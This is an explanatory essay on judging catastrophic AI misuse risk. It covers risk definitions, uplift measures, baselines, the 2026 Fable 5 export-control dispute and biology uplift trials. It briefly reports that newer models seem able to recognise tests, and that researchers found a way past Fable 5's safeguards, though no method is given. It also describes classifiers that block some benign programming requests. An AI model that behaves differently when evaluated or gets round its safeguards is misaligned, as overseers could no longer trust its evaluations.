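# Judging Catastrophic Misuse Risks When the Evidence Supports Concern but Not Proof

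## How severity, likelihood and confidence differ

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by starting an epidemic or disabling a country's power supply. Governments, companies and scientists often have to decide how to guard against it before anyone can say how likely it is.

In early 2026 Anthropic faced such a decision over Claude Opus 4.6, which it described as its strongest model yet in biology. The company's tests could measure how well the model answered questions and how much it helped people with set tasks, but they could not show whether it would help somebody make a weapon in the real world. Uplift is the improvement that AI help brings over what the same person could do without it. Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the company was "not sure how uplift measured on an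 evaluation translates into real world uplift". Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic released the model under stricter protections than it had once thought necessary for any model, and held that the next tier of protections, which it had not yet officially defined, was not needed.

That decision combined separate judgements of severity, likelihood and confidence, which are easy to confuse. Severity was how bad an engineered epidemic would be, and it would be a disaster. Likelihood was whether the model made one noticeably more probable, and confidence was how far the tests could be trusted on that point.

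Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text that can answer questions, write software and suggest experiments. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, cites a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information used by AI to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the record of a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, describes two ways AI might add to the danger. General chatbots may enable more people to attempt hazardous work, and specialised biological design tools may extend what trained scientists can achieve.

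### Three questions about risk, and a fourth

A widely used definition of risk comes from engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. The analyst lists scenarios, and gives each scenario *s* a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole list:

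R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Likelihood, the *p* in each entry, is how probable the outcome is over a stated period, such as a year. The period matters because an outcome is more likely to happen over a longer one. Severity, the *x*, is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a large liner.

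Many engineers use a shorter formula, probability multiplied by damage, which gives an expected loss per year. The TU Delft textbook page *Definition of Risk* presents both versions. Kaplan and Garrick thought the multiplication misleading. If one type of accident kills 1,000 people every year, and an attack with a yearly likelihood of 1% would kill 100,000, both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. A health service can plan for the accidents. The attack would not occur in about nine decades out of ten, but when it did, it would overwhelm every hospital within reach. A single average doesn't show this difference, so Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

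Critics of a large American study of reactor safety had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability too. That estimate can always draw on the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. This fact provides some evidence about reactors that have run for years, but much less about a technology released a few months ago.

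The fourth question is how good the evidence is. Kaplan and Garrick had met it in practice, because people who present a risk curve are soon asked, "How confident are you in the curve?" To answer it, they imagined taking the same course of action many times and counting how often each scenario occurs. The count would be a definite number, but nobody has run the experiment, so the analyst spreads probability over the numbers it might produce. The better the evidence, the narrower the spread. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, describes the probability curve as starting out fat and closing in on the answer as evidence accumulates.

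Confidence is the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, whether the estimated likelihood is high or low. Two estimates of 1% can rest on evidence of very different quality.

| Claim | What the 1% rests on | Range the evidence leaves open | Estimate if one more case occurs in the next year of observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pump of a common type will fail this year | 100 failures in 10,000 pump-years | About 0.8% to 1.2% | 1.01% |
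| Somebody will carry out a new kind of attack this year | Expert judgement with the weight of ten years' observation; no past case | Almost zero to about 10% | 10% |

The last column comes from adding the new case to the old ones and dividing by the new total of years. For the pumps, that gives 101 failures in 10,001 pump-years, which leaves the rate at about 1%. The experts' 1% counts as only 0.1 cases in 10 years, so one attack makes it 1.1 cases in 11 years, which raises the rate to 10%. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* contains a real estimate of this weaker sort. It suggests that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with high uncertainty in all the forecasts.

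Weak evidence does not make the true probability lower. Kaplan gives the example of an experiment in which 100 mice receive a small dose of a chemical and none falls ill. If the dose sickened one mouse in ten, the odds against this result would be about 38,000 to one. But a rate of one in a thousand would produce it about 90% of the time, and a rate of one in ten thousand would produce it 99% of the time. The experiment therefore rules out a high rate but barely helps to distinguish among low ones, and the differences among low rates are what matter when the outcome is the death of millions.

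Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting warned against assuming either that a model's impressive answers will translate into real ability in a laboratory or that today's practical obstacles will last.

### Measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty

Economists draw a related distinction but use the words differently. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but it can pool thousands of houses and treat the losses as a steady cost. It has no similar cases to pool with a first-ever attack. Catastrophic misuse is mostly uncertainty in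 Knight's vocabulary, though in Kaplan and Garrick's it is a risk with a very wide curve.

Knight thought people could still estimate odds they cannot measure. He observed that someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into rough odds and acts on them, and whether those odds are measurable makes no practical difference to that decision. Most conduct rests on what he called "neither entire ignorance nor complete and perfect information, but partial knowledge". He also thought that a sensible person rarely treats a gamble as wholly isolated, because similar ones will follow. He made an exception for decisions that put a whole fortune or a life at stake. A catastrophe belongs with these exceptions because there may be no later chance to make up the loss.

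Kaplan and Garrick argued more boldly that probability is meant for situations where data are scarce, and that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number. The second claim is hard to apply to misuse because people who study it seldom have the same evidence, and they have no agreed method for turning a handful of odd cases and some test scores into a probability. Two careful people may therefore write down different numbers, but doing so is still useful because it opens a vague opinion to criticism.

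Doubt about an event can come partly from chance and partly from what the observer doesn't know. Someone about to toss a fair coin should put heads at 50%, and further study won't improve that estimate. Someone with a bent coin who doesn't know which way it leans should also say 50% for the first toss, but a thousand practice tosses would show the coin's bias. Specialists call the first kind of doubt aleatory and the second epistemic. Aven (2010) describes the usual way of combining them: where similar situations can recur, analysts treat the event as having a real but unknown chance, and use their own probabilities to express what they don't know about that chance.

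AI misuse involves both kinds of uncertainty. As far as any outsider can tell, it may be partly a matter of chance whether some angry person decides next year to attempt an attack. The question of whether a given model helps beginners with laboratory work is much more like the bent coin, because a good enough trial could answer it.

### Why misuse lacks usable frequencies

Analysts can usually count past events when they estimate the likelihood of an accident, but they have far less evidence about deliberate attacks. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly at a power plant. The analyst starts with general knowledge of the turbine's design, adds the shutdown record of similar turbines elsewhere, and then adds the plant's own history. Each addition can narrow the range of plausible shutdown rates.

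Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, compared with an enormous sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. The biological attacks also differ from one another. A religious cult's 1984 poisoning campaign in Oregon and the 2001 anthrax letters hardly belong to one population the way two turbines do.

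We can't tell from such a short record what has held other people back. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Perhaps knowledge was never the main barrier, and very few people want to kill in this way. Or perhaps the few who want to have lacked the knowledge. The record fits both explanations, but AI would raise the risk more under the second, because it supplies knowledge much more readily than motive.

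Unlike mechanical faults, attackers also adapt to defences. The FBI's public warning *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attackers who continually change their techniques. After one developer withdrew an open-source tool that criminals had been using, copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation, according to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an earlier FBI alert. Researchers who measure a success rate against one set of defences may therefore learn little about how well attackers will do against the next.

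Much of the relevant information is secret because attackers conceal their failures and governments classify what they learn about them. Anthropic cited restricted access to information as one reason for its limited understanding of who might attack and with what abilities. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate how judgments of risk depend on knowledge with the story of a Los Angeles man who didn't know that people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was risky. An AI company without access to intelligence files is in a similar position, except that it knows such files exist and may contain evidence of a serious threat or little of importance.

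Evidence about AI also dates quickly because developers replace their models within months, whereas a turbine stays roughly the same while its record builds up. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists meeting noted that the research shaping policy on AI and biology in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Even an excellent trial can therefore describe a model that few people still use. According to Transformer, newer models also seem increasingly able to recognise tests, which makes it harder to tell whether their answers reflect what they can do.

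Without frequencies, analysts have to use other evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence for policy includes observed harms as well as historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They also concede that the science of testing AI is immature and that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. Such evidence can make a danger more or less plausible, but it rarely yields a percentage that deserves much confidence.

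### The evidence in December 2026

The evidence on AI misuse is now much firmer for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Investigators have documented AI-assisted intrusions, including attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. On 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named neither the agencies attacked nor the culprits, though another federal agency described responding to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. AI-assisted hacking clearly happens, but a cyberattack that kills thousands of people is a separate entry in Kaplan and Garrick's list, with its own likelihood, and stolen data is only indirect evidence about it.

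Transformer reported in early 2026 that there had still been no real AI-enabled biological attack. Since then, the public evidence has consisted of tests, trials, ambiguous use and official warnings. Models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, did better on biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports that the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, said in October that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons. This is a statement of concern, meaning a judgement that a danger is plausible and grave enough to deserve attention, without a claim that an attack is under way.

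The most concrete reports came in September, when Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder counts five such cases in *Anthropic report* (2026). The word "could" is important because research that might support a weapon may also be ordinary medical science, and the description doesn't establish what the scientists intended.

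## What is being claimed: assistance, uplift, capability or harm

Someone who says that an AI model "helps with biological weapons" may mean only that it answered a question about a dangerous virus, or may mean that it will contribute to an epidemic. Several other claims lie between these two. They can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest, and each requires evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

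| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The model answers the request | A record of the request and the answer |
| The answer is correct and useful | Specialists check it, or somebody follows a safe equivalent and it works |
| The answer improves on the baseline | People with the model do better than similar people who have only other tools |
| The person can now complete the whole task | Similar people reliably finish a safe equivalent from start to end |
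| Someone will try | Intelligence about particular people, or a record of attempts |
| The attempt will cause mass harm | Past attacks of the same kind, or tested models of how the damage would spread and how defences would hold |

### From an answer to an attack

Assistance is help that a model gives with a task, whether or not the help makes a difference. It is easy to demonstrate, and much safety testing stops there. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that red-teaming (adversarial testing) ends as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could do anything with it. Models can also write wrong instructions as fluently as right ones, and novices, who have no specialist training in the field, are the least able to spot the errors. Google went further with an early version of its Gemini model, asking specialists to judge whether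 the model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

An accurate answer from an AI model may add nothing to what the user could do without it. The baseline is what the same person could do using other available means. If a textbook gives the same explanation, the model has only saved the user the time needed to find it. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. People working alone keep their search engines and documentation, since taking these away would make the model look more helpful than it is. Uplift is the difference between how well people do with the model and how well they do without it. Running the model alone shows how much the person contributes. If the model does as well alone as it does with a person, the user's skill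 hardly matters, and many more people could get the same result.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set safe tasks that resemble parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that a substitute task predicts results on similar tasks, for example by explaining at least a quarter of the variation. That standard is modest because it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation among safe tasks unexplained, and applying the results to a dangerous task requires further extrapolation.

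Capability is what a person, a model or the two together can reliably accomplish, and uplift on one part of a job does not establish capability for the whole. Suppose a project has five steps, and a person has a 50% chance of completing each, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that makes one step certain raises this to only about 6%. A model that instead raises the chance for every step from 50% to 80% makes the chance of finishing about 33%, more than ten times the original figure, although each step improved only by a factor of 1.6. A researcher who tested only one step could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the model's effect on the whole project.

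Volunteers in a trial attempt the task because researchers asked them to, so their success rate does not measure how many people outside the laboratory would want to do the real thing. Someone with both the material and the intent to use it may still not cause a catastrophe. Whoever sent the 2001 anthrax letters had both and killed five people, but an epidemic would also have required an agent that spreads from person to person. The ladder is only rough, because people sometimes attempt attacks they cannot complete, and a failed attack can still kill people.

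Safety rules differ in which of these claims they address. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit applies to the harm itself, whereas AI companies mostly set thresholds for capability and use them as a proxy for risk. A company that announces a model has crossed such a threshold is therefore telling us something about what the model can do, but very little about how probable an attack is.

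### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let *p*₀ be the chance that a person succeeds without the model and *p*₁ the chance with it. Uplift can be the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. Reports often give only one, and the two can leave opposite impressions.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
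| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | 400 |
| 40% | 41% | 1 point | 1.025 | 10 |

The headline "AI doubles the chance of success" would be accurate for both of the first two rows. But an increase from 1% to 2% only reduces failures from 99 to 98 in every 100 attempts, and nobody could build a plan around those odds. When the chance rises from 40% to 80%, failures fall from 60 to 20, which is a success rate a group could rely on.

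Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare a test scored in minutes with one scored in correct answers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute figures for risk, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The ratio is useful for comparing models, but the difference is better for estimating harm. A report that gives *p*₀ and *p*₁ lets readers work out both.

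Ratios are especially unreliable at the extremes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry a safety researcher, and they give a fivefold uplift as an example. When performance is measured as a success rate, it cannot rise fivefold from a baseline above 20%. Researchers who designed a study around that figure could dismiss a jump from 40% to 80% as too small to matter.

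If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio of assisted to unassisted success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, since the model has apparently enabled something that was impossible before. That is sensible, but small trials will sometimes produce an infinite ratio by chance. Suppose none of 20 people completes a task unaided, while three out of 20 complete it with the model. If the true unaided rate were 10%, a group of 20 would still produce no successes about 12% of the time, and the real ratio might be only 1.5. A trial that finds no statistically significant uplift may also have been too small to detect it, so Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers who report that a model is safe to set limits beforehand and show that any effect lies within them.

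Neither measure includes the number of people who try. If ten people a year attempt something with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If a model doubles the chance of success and also raises the number of people who try to 30 a year, the expected number rises sixfold, to 0.6 a year. Even a perfect trial would show only the doubling in each person's chance of success.

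### Which baseline to use

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds over some baseline, and its absolute risk is the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates and case studies to estimate how often an attack would succeed without a language model, and then adds the model. That baseline is fixed, but many companies use one that changes over time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including unaided human performance, the technology available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one.

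The choice of baseline can determine whether the measured uplift is large or small. Suppose an unaided novice succeeds at some task 5% of the time, last year's models raised that to 20%, and a new one raises it to 22%. The new model's uplift is 17 percentage points compared with no AI, but two points compared with last year's models. The first figure measures how much better a novice does with the model than unaided, and the second measures what would change if this company withdrew its product while the others stayed on sale. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they mean.

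Williams and colleagues explain why companies like to compare their models with competitors'. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards may lose a company money and customers without making the world much safer. This argument is reasonable, but it requires the company to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, which developers struggle to establish even for their own models. The total risk may also grow with the number of users, and an attacker may combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

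Small additions also compound. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 10% over the model before it, the risk ends at 2.6 times its starting level, though no developer has had to report an increase of more than 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason. Its main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot take back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. But it warns that this comparison, made on release day, does not settle how much harm may follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

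Competition makes the drift worse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that when companies measure themselves against one another, any company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. They also report the counter-argument of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if less careful ones press ahead. That is a good reason for common rules, but no reason to think the total risk is low.

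### Concern without accusation

A claim asserts that one of the statements on the ladder is true, while a concern, like the one the head of MI5 voiced about biological weapons, does not. People often confuse the two when a model refuses a request, because a refusal feels like an accusation. Three requests illustrate the difference.

A student asks a chatbot how vaccines train the immune system. The developer should let the model answer whether or not the student is harmless, because the explanation is in any school biology book and a malicious reader would gain nothing from it.

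If a man who says he is writing a thriller asks for a complete, working plan for making a virus spread more easily between people, the model should decline. The developer cannot check his story, and whatever rule it applies to him will apply to everyone else who sends the same request. Refusing is right even though he is probably telling the truth, since far more people write thrillers than plan epidemics, and even though the plan might well have contained mistakes that made it useless. The developer can truthfully tell him that it does not provide such plans to anybody, but it has no grounds for telling him that he is dangerous.

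Some AI systems will restrict routine work, such as a programmer's request for help with an error in her company's login page. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests for possible cyberattacks. The company set them to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A blocked request goes to an older, less capable model, so the programmer still gets help, though perhaps worse help. The restriction implies only that Anthropic cannot reliably separate requests like hers from harmful ones.

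She is still worse off, and a developer that has a concern must still give reasons. If the developer blocked the vaccine question too, it would have to explain how the answer could add to anyone's ability to do harm.

### The Fable 5 export controls

A government can also restrict a whole model because of a concern, as the United States did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work and offered Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then reported a way to bypass those safeguards.

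Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and the Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after five that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing either model without a government licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

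Officials described their concern in several ways. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the order cited a rule written specifically for such users. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports other officials' claim that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

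These statements belong at different points on the ladder. The remark about full cyber abilities is a factual claim, which testing could confirm or refute, about what the model would do for a user. Lutnick's letter was about who might use the models. None of the officials said that an attack was under way, and an order based on concern did not require one. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a report that officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings justified national security concerns. Even if they did, they had proved only that a safeguard could fail, which is far from proving that the failure would lead to a catastrophe.

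Anthropic replied with an argument about uplift. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said that the bypass had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. By 30 June the company had tested this more fully. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

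If those tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing beyond the baseline. The result for Kimi also bears directly on Lutnick's fear, because a Chinese intelligence service hardly needs an American model to do what a Chinese model already does.

A handful of outputs shows only the minimum that a bypass can yield, and officials believed this bypass could yield much more. Anthropic said that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that thousands of hours of testing before release had found no way to unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once. To settle the dispute, testers would have to use the bypass on tasks that weaker models fail, and neither side has published such a test. Anthropic also pointed out that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that led to actual harm, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days by then, so this was very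 weak evidence.

The reply also doesn't show that the baseline is safe. Herrera and Nolan quote Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker and opposed the controls, as saying that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". Jassy had also told the Treasury secretary that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. If ordinary models are already dangerous, the fact that Fable 5 only matches them is a reason to worry about them. A release that adds almost nothing can still be one of the small additions that compound.

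Comparing outputs is also irrelevant to theft or copying. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which China might then try to copy. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

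Anthropic's argument is stronger as an objection to singling out one product. If the government was worried about the level of ability described in Amazon's report, GPT-5.5 and several older Claude models had it too, so withdrawing Fable 5 left attackers with about the same capabilities as before. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A government might accept that result, but it would have to defend it openly, and this order was sent by letter to one company. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments.

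Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in everyday programming. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the officials. The withdrawal therefore does not show who was right, because it is equally consistent with a serious weakness that Anthropic repaired and a minor one that officials came to see as minor. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which favours the second explanation, although the company is the only public source for that judgement.

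Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could find it. Because existing tools include other AI models, the same bypass will score lower on the first measure as those models improve, even if what it lets an attacker do is still just as dangerous.

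## What trials of AI help in biology have shown

Researchers can measure uplift most directly with a randomised trial, randomly assigning who may use AI and comparing the two groups. Random assignment spreads talent and experience roughly evenly, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the AI. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn skills that scientists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

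The AI group did no better on the main outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core work (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

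### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but nobody could ask another person for help. The AI group could also use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off. At the start, these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

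The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Building a virus from scratch requires all three, so the researchers decided before the trial began that the main outcome would be whether participants completed all of them. The scientists who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

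| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew them successfully, against 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately, so even if AI made no difference, there was roughly a 10% chance of at least one result that strong. The gain is probably real, because the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

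Hong and colleagues then split the work into 22 smaller steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because the same people take the steps in sequence, and anyone who starts well counts as a success at several steps in a row.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised a further analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3. Both estimates suggest a modest benefit, but neither range rules out AI having no effect.

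### How large an effect the trial could have missed

When only nine people out of 153 succeed, luck matters a great deal. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The difference between the groups was 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves such a difference, comes from the success rates and the sizes of the groups:

√[(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77) + (0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76)] = 0.038, or 3.8 points

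The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. If the true baseline is 6.6%, the upper end would mean that AI nearly doubled the success rate, to almost 13%. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and expressed the interval as a ratio, from 0.24 to 2.62. By that estimate, AI could have done anything from cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half.

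A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. The researchers had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The work turned out to be much harder than they expected. They later calculated that, at the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to 12.4%.

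A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group, where *p*₀ is the success rate without AI and *p*₁ the rate with it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. By this formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% takes about 320 people per group, or 640 in all, more than four times as many as took part. If the tasks were easy enough for 30% of people to finish unaided, about 40 per group would be enough to detect a rise to 60%.

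### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A glance round a room is good evidence that there is no dog in it and poor evidence that there are no fleas. What matters is how likely the observer was to see the thing if it was there. A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a trial that finds no significant uplift, it is

P(no significant result, if AI has no effect) ÷ P(no significant result, if AI has the supposed effect)

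The top of the fraction is about 0.95, because the researchers allowed a 5% chance of a false positive. The bottom is the chance of missing a real effect, which is one minus the power.

| Supposed effect of AI | Chance of missing it | Likelihood ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 6.6% to 12.4% | 64% | 1.5 |
| Success rises from 6.6% to 17.4% | 27% | 3.5 |
| Any effect that a trial has 90% power to detect | 10% | 9.5 |

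Suppose someone initially thought that "no effect" and "a near doubling" were equally likely. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise their probability of no effect from 50% to 60%, which is little reason to change a safety policy. If the trial had kept its planned statistical power, the same finding would have raised that probability to 90%.

Calling the result "not significant" also leaves out that the AI group did slightly worse than the other group, which would be unusual if the true effect were a doubling. In a fuller comparison, which uses the counts themselves and gives each hypothesis the baseline that fits it best, the results favour no effect over an exact doubling by about 2.6 to 1, and over a fivefold increase by almost 40 to 1. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and strong evidence against a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example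 of an uplift that would worry a safety researcher. It is strong evidence only about novices using models from mid-2025.

### Why AI can beat virologists and barely help a beginner

Tests on computers had led many people to expect more. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, recalls in an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

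Novices also do much better on computer-based problems when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices a range of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, those with only the internet answered correctly about 5% of the time, and those with AI more than 17%. The published figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the same virology test that o3 had taken, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts, who had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question, averaged 22%.

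Ten of the participants did most of the study's written tests, alternating between using AI and working without it, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few people found some of the questions online. These flaws could distort the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

Earlier controlled studies, including those by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, compared written answers and plans instead of laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that such studies found limited evidence that AI helped beyond what the internet already offered.

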